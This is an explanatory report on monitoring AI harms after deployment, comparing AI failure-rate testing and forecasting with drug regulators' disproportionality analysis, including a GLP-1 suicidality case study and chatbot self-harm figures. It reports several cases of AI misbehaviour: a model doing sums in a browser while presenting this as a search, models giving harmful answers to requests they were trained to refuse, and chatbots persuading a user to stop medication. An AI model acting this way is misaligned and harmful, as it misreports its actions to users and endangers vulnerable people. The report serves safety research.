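# Monitoring harms that appear only after an AI system is widely deployed

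## Why some harms cannot be seen before wide use

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them before release. Testers ask a model thousands of questions, try to provoke it into misbehaving, and count the failures. These tests miss some harms that become visible only when large numbers of people use the system. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how an AI system behaves after release and what effects its use has.

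Monitoring starts with a count of harms, which means little without the exposure, the amount of use in which a harm could occur. Exposure can be measured in users, conversations or miles driven, for example. The harm rate is the number of harms divided by the exposure, so it depends on which measure is chosen. If 30 users are injured over ten million conversations, the rate is 3 per million conversations, but if each user has a hundred conversations, the rate is 300 per million users. Outsiders often have no measure of exposure. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) reported that information on who uses which AI models was available only through high-level surveys and traces of online activity, because the companies hosting the models were unwilling to disclose more due to competition and privacy concerns. Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects and partly work around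 it with disproportionality analysis, which compares an event's share of one product's reports with its share of other products' reports.

A harm rate is also specific to a model version, meaning the exact model, instructions and settings that served a user at a given time. A company can change any of these without changing the product's name. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). For the typical kind, the rate changed more during the life of one released model than between that model and its successor. Edits to the model's standing instructions may explain part of the change, but the team could not isolate their effect.

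### Rare, slow and population-level harms

Testing can miss a harm that is rare, such as a chatbot giving dangerous instructions once in a million requests. It can also miss a harm that develops slowly, as when a user becomes attached to a chatbot over months or a doctor's skill fades through reliance on software. Other harms are visible only across a population, not in any single interaction. For example, a hiring model can reject an applicant on grounds that look defensible in that one case, but if every employer in the trade uses the same model, the applicant has nowhere left to apply. Researchers call this type of harm correlated failure. A harm can also be hard to detect for more than one of these reasons, such as a slow harm that affects only a few users.

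Rarity is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose that every conversation has the same chance p of failure and that conversations are independent. The chance of no failures in n conversations is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

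A developer who runs 10,000 test conversations without a failure can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion conversations would produce 300,000 failures. The true number may well be zero, but the developer cannot tell from this test. To rule out rates above one in a billion, the developer would need three billion test conversations without a failure.

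Even this overstates what the test can show, because the rule assumes that test conversations resemble real ones and that someone recognises every failure. Developers often pick test prompts for their difficulty instead. A clean result can also be luck, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 313 harmful requests on five openly available models that had been trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 attempts per request, with ordinary randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. One innocuous-looking paraphrase of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4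 from about one in a million to 19%.

Larger tests help. If ten times as many conversations show no harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm falls tenfold, and a large enough sample will catch a harmful answer that occurs once in a million.

Adding more test questions does not help detect harms that develop slowly. Even a billion questions, each with one reply, would not show what happens to a user who comes back every evening for six months. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that harms such as emotional dependence and loss of skill build up over months of interaction and are "undetectable in principle" by static content checks before release. This is true of content checks, but a developer could still enrol volunteers before release and follow them for six months. That would be a different experiment from a larger test, and the company might have replaced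 the model version by the time the results came in.

Checking more replies one at a time also does not reveal harms that arise only across a population. Ten million replies can each pass inspection while the harm comes from how they resemble one another, or from what happens when one system's output becomes another's input. Stein and Dunlop argue that test questions, a common way to evaluate a model, cannot assess harm to a society, and that nobody can list in advance the consequences of two AI systems interacting. Researchers can simulate many systems together, but they must decide beforehand which ones will interact and on what terms.

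### Forecasting rare behaviour before release

A serious objection to the argument from rarity is that the rule of three counts each test only as a pass or a fail, which leaves out how close each pass came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that information to predict failures that no test has yet produced.

Their starting point is the elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a given query produces the behaviour in question. A query that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt, so p can be small without being zero. The forecast then runs as follows:

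1. Estimate p for each query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and compare each with S(ψ), the share of queries that score above it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, gives reason to expect nearly a straight line: log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.
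4. Fit the line and extend it. The score that one query in n exceeds is −(log n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

Suppose that one test query in a hundred has a p of at least one in a million, and one in a thousand has a p of at least one in 10,000. The straight line implies that −log p shrinks by a constant factor, here 1.5, with every tenfold increase in queries. So before seeing a single failure, the developer has a warning that the worst query in 10,000 should have a p of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

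Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. For the worst single query, across a wider range of models and sample sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method being tested. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute, although a real answer could be worded in many ways. A smaller check on complete answers from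 Claude 3.5 Haiku also went well.

The forecasts have several limits, most of which the team states. A line through ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test set. The team had to generate the larger set of queries to check the forecast, so the experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones takes six. The test queries also came from the same source as the queries they stood in for, so the experiments didn't account for changes in what people ask.

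*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later applied the extrapolation to prompts labelled "toxic" in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The behaviour being forecast was a reply that opens with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. According to the paper's error analysis, this can happen when a rare kind of input is missing from the test set, which always pushes the forecast too low. Random noise usually pushes it too high, and a bend in the line can push it either way. In one constructed experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the line was usually fitted only to the milder prompts. Jones and colleagues had generated all their queries for a given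 substance from a single instruction, which probably made the tail smoother than it would be in real traffic.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures fall on the forecast line, rather than changing the forecast. In an artificial game in which the model must keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold. They have tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

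Others have reduced the number of samples needed for the underlying estimates. Angell and colleagues steer a model towards harmful answers, sample from the steered copy, and reweight the results to recover the original model's probabilities. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, but it requires access to the model's internal weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need no such access and can work with as few as 200 queries. However, they draw their prompts from a mathematical distribution they constructed, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. Any extrapolation from repeated attempts also has a limit. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts at each problem determine only n moments (summary quantities such as the mean) of the distribution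 of difficulty across problems, so a forecast for more than n attempts rests partly on an assumed shape for that distribution.

In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues at OpenAI estimate how often a model will misbehave before it is released. They take real conversations with an older model, delete its last reply, have the unreleased model write a new one, and count the misbehaviour. After release, they run the same count on live traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, covers only disallowed content such as sexual material. On those categories, the simulation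 was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. They report that the simulation's typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5.

This is the best evidence so far that a developer can estimate ordinary misbehaviour in advance, though it is mixed. For GPT-5.4, the only release with forecasts fixed before anyone looked at the outcome, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It also badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and live systems, which engineers can reduce.

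The method can still miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a billion messages would include 5,000 cases. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

The simulation can reveal misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for. For example, an automated search of simulated replies would have caught calculator hacking before it first appeared in GPT-5.1. But the simulation stops after a single reply, so it does not follow a user through months of conversation or measure the combined effects on many users. Forecasting therefore weakens the case for waiting when a harm is rare, but not when it is slow or spread across a population.

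### NIST's survey of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, describes what practitioners find hard about monitoring. It draws on 87 papers and three online workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 people from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 participants from companies, universities and other bodies. Staff took near-verbatim notes instead of recording, and two reviewers sorted the remarks by theme. The team did the same with excerpts from the papers. The report shows where experts think monitoring is difficult, but it doesn't measure how often monitoring fails.

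The survey divides monitoring into six categories:

| Category | Question | A difficulty on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Tracking performance over long periods |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Little research on how people and AI systems change each other's behaviour |
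| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour by the system |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit to people |

Rao and colleagues cover population-level harms mainly under large-scale impacts, where they list two gaps. The first is a lack of measures of benefit. Workshop participants asked how to define impact at all, and how to tell whether some groups suffer more than their share of adverse events. The second concerns incident logs, which record events one at a time. A small harm spread across thousands of people may be invisible in each person's case, so nobody has an event to log. The survey also describes a practical barrier, the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can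 download and run. Their makers cannot recall them or monitor their use from a central place.

The survey lists two barriers related to the pace of change. The first is that human reviewers cannot keep up as a system gains users, and participants were unsure how far to let one language model judge another's output instead. The second is that the technology keeps changing. Participants said it was hard to adapt to vendors' rapid releases and to check new features before they reach users, and one paper in the survey warns that today's standards are unlikely to suffice in a year. These changes also make slow harms harder to study. The survey notes that some measurements need long-term tracking, but a year-long study may span several model versions, and researchers may be unable to tell which one caused the harm.

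To keep the work manageable, Rao and colleagues cover only measurements of an AI system and the components that interact with it directly. They leave out societal indicators, broader economic trends and the diffusion of AI models. This scope fits poorly with a category called large-scale impacts, since a change in employment or public trust would show up first in societal indicators. The exclusion also covers measures of adoption, which an outsider would need to estimate exposure.

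## How drug regulators find side effects in reports

Since the 1960s, drug regulators have looked for harms without knowing how many people took the drug. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, became a popular remedy for morning sickness. In late 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, separately linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that about 1.5% of babies have birth defects, while almost 20% of those whose mothers had taken thalidomide had severe ones. The drug harmed some 10,000 children.

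Most countries had no official place for a doctor to report a suspected side effect. Britain and Australia set up national reporting schemes in 1964, and in 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) began pooling reports from ten countries. These schemes are the basis of modern pharmacovigilance, the detection and assessment of harms from medicines, especially after they go on sale. They collect adverse event reports, in which a patient, doctor or company describes a harm they suspect a product caused.

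McBride could calculate a percentage because he knew how many of his patients had taken the drug. An official reading reports from a whole country does not know how many people took each medicine without trouble. Disproportionality analysis replaces the missing number with a comparator, usually the reports about every other drug in the database.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports. Drug X appears in 1,000 of them, and 20 of those list liver failure. The other 99,000 reports are about other drugs, and 495 of them list liver failure.

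| | Liver failure | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 495 | d = 98,505 | 99,000 |
| Total | 515 | 99,485 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 2% of drug X's reports and 0.5% of the rest. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the first share by the second:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.02 / 0.005 = 4.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

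ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = ad / bc ≈ 4.1

The two are close whenever the event is a small part of both rows. To get a 95% interval for the ROR, analysts take its natural logarithm, add and subtract 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), and exponentiate both results. Here the interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.4. Nearly all of its width comes from the term 1/a, because a is 20, by far the smallest number in the table.

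The information component (IC) starts from the number of reports that would name both drug X and liver failure if the two were unrelated. Drug X has 1% of all reports, so it should have about 1% of the 515 liver failures, which is 5.15. The IC is the logarithm, to base 2, of the observed count divided by this expected count:

IC = log₂(20 / 5.15) ≈ 1.96

An IC of 0 means the database holds as many reports as expected, and each additional point means the ratio of actual to expected reports doubles. Analysts often add 0.5 to both the actual and expected counts, as *Updated Insights on Cardiac and Vascular Risks of Proton Pump Inhibitors* does. That lowers the IC in this example slightly, to 1.86.

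The added 0.5 matters much more when counts are small. If a rarely used drug and a rare event have an expected count of 0.01, a single report, which could be a coincidence or a typing error, makes the observed count 100 times the expected one. A hundred reports where one was expected give the same ratio but are far stronger evidence. With 0.5 added to each count, the single report's ratio drops to 2.9, while the ratio for the hundred reports drops only to 67. This adjustment, which statisticians call shrinkage, amounts to assuming at the start that the drug and the event are unrelated, and giving up that assumption as reports accumulate.

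The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) also shrinks the ratio of observed to expected reports, but it uses the whole database to estimate how much to shrink it. The method assumes that the count for each drug-event pair follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE, where E is the expected count and λ is the pair's underlying ratio. It then fits a mixture of two gamma distributions to the values of λ across all pairs, which allows most pairs to lie near 1 and a few far above it. Bayes' rule combines this overall pattern with the pair's own count to give a distribution of plausible values for λ, and the EBGM is the geometric mean of that distribution. The overall pattern has a large influence on the EBGM of a pair with one report and little on that of a pair with hundreds, which stays close to its raw ratio. Analysts usually calculate E separately within groups such as age and sex, so that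 a drug for the elderly does not stand out merely because its users have the illnesses of old age. The table above is not enough to calculate drug X's EBGM, which also depends on every other pair in the database.

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, give the usual alarm thresholds:

| Measure | Usual threshold | Drug X |
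|---|---|---|
| PRR | PRR of at least 2, chi-square of at least 4, at least 3 reports | 4.0, about 41, and 20 reports |
| ROR | Lower end of 95% interval above 1, at least 3 reports | 2.6, and 20 reports |
| IC | Lower end of 95% interval above 0 | About 1.1 |
| EBGM | Lower end of 90% interval at least 2 | Needs the whole database |

Chi-square measures how far the counts depart from what chance alone would produce. Some analysts require five reports instead of three.

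Drug X passes every test that can be run on the table, but it has only reached the first stage of an investigation. Cutroneo and colleagues distinguish a high ratio from a signal, which is a pattern in reports that suggests a possible new harm and calls for investigation. Before treating the ratio as a signal, a reviewer should read the individual reports and check whether the drug's official product information already lists the reaction. The written accounts in the reports may show, for example, that a patient's liver was failing before the first dose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves these accounts out of its public files to protect patients' privacy, so outside researchers often calculate the ratios without reading the cases.

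### Missing reports, publicity and masking

Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, note that only a small proportion of adverse events reach a regulator. This under-reporting does not necessarily change the ROR. If doctors report one in twenty cases of everything, all four cells of the table shrink by the same factor and the ROR stays the same. It also stays the same if they report a larger share of cases for new drugs, because a and b grow by the same factor, or if they report liver failure more often than rashes, because a and c do. The number of people taking drug X cancels out too, because it multiplies both a and b. Analysts can therefore use the method without exposure data, as long as people do not report this particular event with this particular drug unusually often or rarely.

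Press coverage can break that condition. Suppose newspapers link drug X to liver failure, and 30 more people report cases they would otherwise have left unreported. The risk has not changed, but drug X now has 50 liver failures in 1,030 reports, and its PRR rises from 4.0 to about 9.7. A rise in reports caused by publicity rather than by more harm is called stimulated reporting.

The ROR also rises, to 10.2, with a 95% interval of 7.5 to 13.7. This interval is entirely above the old one because it accounts for chance but not for a change in who reports. Shrinkage does not help either, because it protects against small counts and publicity makes the count larger, so the IC still rises from about 1.9 to 3.0. An analyst can recalculate the ratios using only reports that arrived before the first news story, but this discards the newest data and cannot remove the effect of earlier rumours.

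Masking has the opposite effect. Suppose another drug, known for causing liver failure, adds 1,500 reports of it to the original database. Liver failure now makes up 2% of the comparator's reports instead of 0.5%, and drug X's PRR falls from 4.0 to 1.0. An analyst who notices the other drug can remove its reports and recalculate. Drug X's own reports can also hide the event. If drug X had 4,000 extra reports of nausea in the original database, its 20 liver failures would make up only 0.4% of its reports, and its PRR would be 0.8.

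None of these ratios is a harm rate. If 10,000 people took drug X and every case of liver failure was reported, the 20 reports would mean 1 case per 500 users. If 10 million people took it and one case in ten was reported, there would be 200 cases, or 1 per 50,000 users. The table is the same in both situations, although the risk differs a hundredfold.

An ROR of 4 also doesn't mean that the drug quadruples the risk. If the manufacturer changed drug X so that it caused half as many other complaints, b would fall from 980 to 490 and the ROR would double, even though liver failure would be no more common than before.

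### Suicidal thoughts and GLP-1 drugs

GLP-1 receptor agonists such as semaglutide (Ozempic and Wegovy) and liraglutide (Victoza and Saxenda) mimic a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite. Doctors first prescribed them for type 2 diabetes and later for obesity. In July 2023 Iceland's medicines agency flagged several reports of suicidal thoughts and self-harm among users, as Manalac recounts in *EMA Finds No Link Between GLP-1 Drugs and Suicidal Thoughts, Self-Harm*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) opened a review, and the FDA began its own investigation the same month.

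KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels* cites a 2023 Reuters count of 265 reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the FDA's database since 2010. More than 20 million people a year were taking semaglutide or liraglutide by 2023. Many people in a group that large would have had suicidal thoughts without the drugs, so the count could not show whether the drugs were adding to them.

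*Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* (Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues, 2024) searched the WHO's database, which held about 36 million reports on 30 August 2023. Suicidal thoughts appeared in 94 of the 30,527 reports on semaglutide, or 0.31%, compared with 0.21% across the database. Semaglutide's reporting odds ratio (ROR) was 1.45 (95% interval 1.18 to 1.77) and its information component (IC) was 0.53 (0.19 to 0.78), so both passed their thresholds. Liraglutide had an ROR of 1.04 and did not pass. The researchers wrote that the semaglutide finding "warrants urgent clarification".

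Semaglutide's ROR depended heavily on what it was compared with. It was 3.9 against metformin and 5.6 against dapagliflozin, both diabetes drugs. The ROR against the full database was likely lower in part because that database includes antidepressants and other psychiatric drugs, whose users often report suicidal thoughts. Comparing semaglutide with diabetes drugs avoids that problem but creates another, because people who take semaglutide to lose weight may differ from people who take metformin for diabetes.

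Patients' existing illnesses also complicated the result. When the team left out reports that mentioned an antidepressant, the ROR fell to 1.28 and the lower end of the IC's interval fell below zero, so the pair no longer passed both tests. Among reports that did mention one, the ROR was 4.45. Semaglutide might affect people with depression more strongly, but their depression could also explain the reports.

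The same analysis gave semaglutide an ROR of 0.16 for suicide attempts and 0.10 for completed suicides. Nobody concluded that semaglutide prevents nine in ten suicides, as the second figure would imply if these ratios measured risk.

Publicity may also have contributed to the finding. The data continued for eight weeks after the EMA opened its review, and the share of semaglutide reports describing suicidal or self-injurious events rose from zero in 2017 to 0.8% in 2023. Yearly totals cannot separate the effect of the news from the effect of wider use for weight loss.

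Other analyses of reports had conflicting results. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidal Ideation* used European reports up to 10 July 2023, only a week into the EMA's review, which left little time for stimulated reporting. Compared with dulaglutide, another GLP-1 drug, the ROR for suicidal events was 2.1 for semaglutide and 4.0 for liraglutide. Schoretsanitis and colleagues had found the opposite order for suicidal thoughts. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events*, which used the FDA's database, found no excess of suicidal thoughts for any GLP-1 obesity drug, but it found an ROR of 18.1 for completed suicide with liraglutide, based on very few cases. The WHO data had given an ROR of 0.18 for the same drug and event.

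Clinical trials offered a firmer comparison, because researchers assigned people to the drug at random and knew how many had taken it. In the trials that led to liraglutide's approval for weight loss, 9 of 3,384 people on the drug (0.27%) reported suicidal thoughts, against 2 of 1,941 on placebo (0.10%), according to Schoretsanitis and colleagues. *Association of Glucagon‐Like Peptide‐1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidality*, a systematic review, describes what appear to be the same 5,325 participants. When researchers gave everyone the same standard questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, 1.0% in each group reported having them, so the difference seen in the small number of adverse event reports disappeared.

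In January 2024 the FDA (2024) announced that the reports often contained too little information to show a clear relationship and that it had found no link in the trials. The trials had too few cases, however, to rule out a small risk. Three months later the EMA's safety committee concluded, based on trials and two studies of electronic health records, that the evidence did not support a causal link (EMA, *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024*, 2024).

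The FDA (2026) then combined 91 placebo-controlled trials covering 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It also used Sentinel, its network of health insurance claims and patient records, to follow 2.2 million people with type 2 diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT2 inhibitor, a different type of diabetes medicine.

This second study had the denominator that the report databases lacked. The Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* gives adjusted rates of 1.13 cases of intentional self-harm per 1,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year) on GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 on SGLT2 inhibitors. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly cases occur in the two groups, was 0.93, with a 95% interval of 0.81 to 1.08. The ratio was 0.94 in a comparison with a third type of diabetes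 drug. The first interval does not rule out an increase of up to 8%, or about one extra case per 10,000 person-years.

These studies do not cover every patient or every outcome. Insurance claims record self-harm that led to medical care, not suicidal thoughts, and everyone in the main comparison had diabetes. The trials also measured suicidal thoughts, but trials usually exclude people who are already suicidal. Health Canada's *Summary Safety Review* had found no evidence of a link in people with type 2 diabetes but too little information to decide about people with obesity. Its reviewers read 15 cases in detail and judged 12 possibly linked to the drugs, but they could not confirm a link because they knew too little about the patients' earlier mental health, other medicines and circumstances.

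On 13 January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound (tirzepatide, a related drug). Each product had carried the warning since its approval because of experience with older weight-loss drugs, not because of the 2023 reports.

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) had just done the opposite. On 1 December 2025, it extended a suicide warning to all GLP-1 drugs on the Australian market (Australian Pharmacist, 2025). According to the TGA's *GLP-1 RAs*, its expert advisers had found insufficient evidence of a link but wanted consistent labels across the class. The TGA's record of their meeting shows that they also weighed "the importance of validating community concerns" against the risk of undue alarm. The two regulators disagreed about whether to warn patients, even though neither thought the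 evidence established a link.

A different concern about the same drugs ended with a new US warning. In an analysis published in March 2026 and covered by Eyewire, Douros, Renoux and Suissa found a possible link between some semaglutide products and loss of blood supply to the optic nerve in side-effect reports sent to the FDA. On 9 November, the FDA announced in its *MedWatch Alert* (2026) that every GLP-1 drug must carry a warning about one form of this condition, which can cause permanent loss of vision in one eye. Xinhua's *U.S. FDA requires warning on potential eye risk for GLP-1 drugs* (2026) reports that, across 126 randomised trials, there were 6.4 cases per 100,000 person-years on GLP-1 drugs and 3.8 on placebo or other diabetes medicines. That is about one extra case per 38,000 person-years. The FDA calls the risk "potential", and Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA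 Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026) notes that the trials included only 15 probable cases and that animal data showed no mechanism.

In both cases, regulators needed data on how many people had taken the drugs, and for how long, to interpret the reports. Judging the reports of suicidal thoughts took the EMA nine months and the FDA two and a half years. Semaglutide remained the same molecule throughout, but an AI company could have replaced its model many times in that period.

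### How often signals prove right

Nobody has a reliable overall figure for how often these signals prove right, largely because few researchers follow them up. Loke and colleagues collected 56 suspected side effects of 24 drugs from disproportionality analyses published from 2017 to 2021 that claimed to have found new side effects. They then searched for later studies that had tested these claims and found none that confirmed any of them. One suspected side effect was miscarriage with antiviral drugs, and a later study of patients found no association with adverse birth outcomes. The search found no tests of the other 55, so they may be real or false. Regulators and companies may have checked some of them without publishing the results.

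An earlier study by the same group found similar neglect of individual case reports. Almost six years after publication, 52 of 63 reports of suspected side effects had received no detailed evaluation, and controlled studies had supported only three of the 63.

Loke and colleagues also describe two attempts to check the ratios against better evidence. Beau-Lejdstrom and colleagues started with 150 randomly chosen drugs, but found matching results in Cochrane reviews, which systematically combine clinical studies, for only 125 side effects of six drugs. The RORs correlated only weakly with the reviews' odds ratios. Macia-Martinez and colleagues found a significant correlation with observational studies, but they used 15 drug-event pairs for which European regulators already had good evidence for action. Their result suggests that larger ratios tend to accompany larger risks when the side effect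 is real. It does not show how many high ratios are false alarms, because they left out doubtful cases.

Reports have nevertheless led to many important decisions. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* cites a review which found that about two thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009, such as withdrawals and the most prominent warnings, relied on spontaneous reports. This is good evidence that regulators would miss serious harms without a reporting system. But the review covers only cases where the FDA acted, so it leaves out the reports and high ratios that led to no action.

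Searching reports for drug-event associations probably produces many false signals. If an analyst tests 100,000 unrelated drug-event pairs, the lower end of the 95% interval will be above 1 for about 2,500 of them by chance. The public databases are free, and a researcher with an online calculator can quickly run hundreds of comparisons and publish the ones that stand out. Loke and colleagues cite an assessment of published analyses that found causal language in the abstract or conclusion of 40% of them, although the method cannot show that a drug caused an event.

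Cutroneo and colleagues consider reports the best source of data on rare, serious events that are often caused by drugs, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous abnormal heart rhythm. Such events have few other causes, so even a handful of reports about one drug deserves attention. Suicidal thoughts are much more common and have many other causes, so a handful of reports is much weaker evidence that a drug or chatbot caused them.

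## Chatbots and self-harm: counting reports without knowing exposure

People who suspected that a chatbot had contributed to a delusion or a suicide had no official place to report it, as doctors had no official place to report harm from thalidomide. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following year Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, asked in a journal article whether chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. Chatbot users and especially their relatives have been writing to him about the danger ever since, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

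The wider public learned of the problem from the press and the courts. In 2024 journalists reported the suicide of a 14-year-old who had spent months in a relationship with a persona on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message looks dangerous. Families sued, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the cases.

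Psychiatrists collected these stories, and an August 2025 article in Psychiatric Times included a woman with severe mental illness whom ChatGPT had persuaded that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop taking her medication. A follow-up there in October noted that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had monitored chatbot harms systematically. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that in September OpenAI had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. On 27 October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI published its first figures on how many users were in distress.

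### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of users who show each of three kinds of distress in a given week. According to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so even a tiny share was a large number of people.

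| Sign | Share of weekly users | Users, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row. OpenAI also counted messages and found that 0.05% contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, 0.01% contained signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.03% contained signs of heightened attachment.

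To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like and had clinicians review them. It then used a detection system to flag matching conversations. Detecting anything so rare is error-prone. Suppose that 0.1% of users are planning suicide, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.19% of users, and just over half of those would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it tolerates some false alarms to catch more real cases. But the announcement doesn't give the detector's error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether 0.15% is too high or too low.

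The figures OpenAI published are closer to a measure of exposure than of harm, and a perfect detector would not have changed that. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a plan for suicide may have made the plan before opening the app, and may get a reply that helps.

OpenAI separately estimated that an October update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, had cut the rate of undesired replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations, an automated grader approved 91% of the updated model's replies, up from 77% for the August version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across the three kinds of distress.

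More than 900 million people a week were using ChatGPT by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share with signs of suicidal planning had stayed at 0.15%, that would be about 1.35 million people, but OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods and users changed. In June, several US states subpoenaed the company over user safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). That autumn, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use, which Chakarian (2026) covered in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, alongside evidence that a safeguard meant to warn parents had not worked. Researchers were still relying on the shares OpenAI had published in October 2025 a year later.

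### Searching psychiatric records

Østergaard and two colleagues looked for harm in hospital records, which they could study without a company's cooperation. Their study covered all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched the patients' 10.7 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings generated with ChatGPT. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers independently read each of these notes and discussed the doubtful ones until they agreed.

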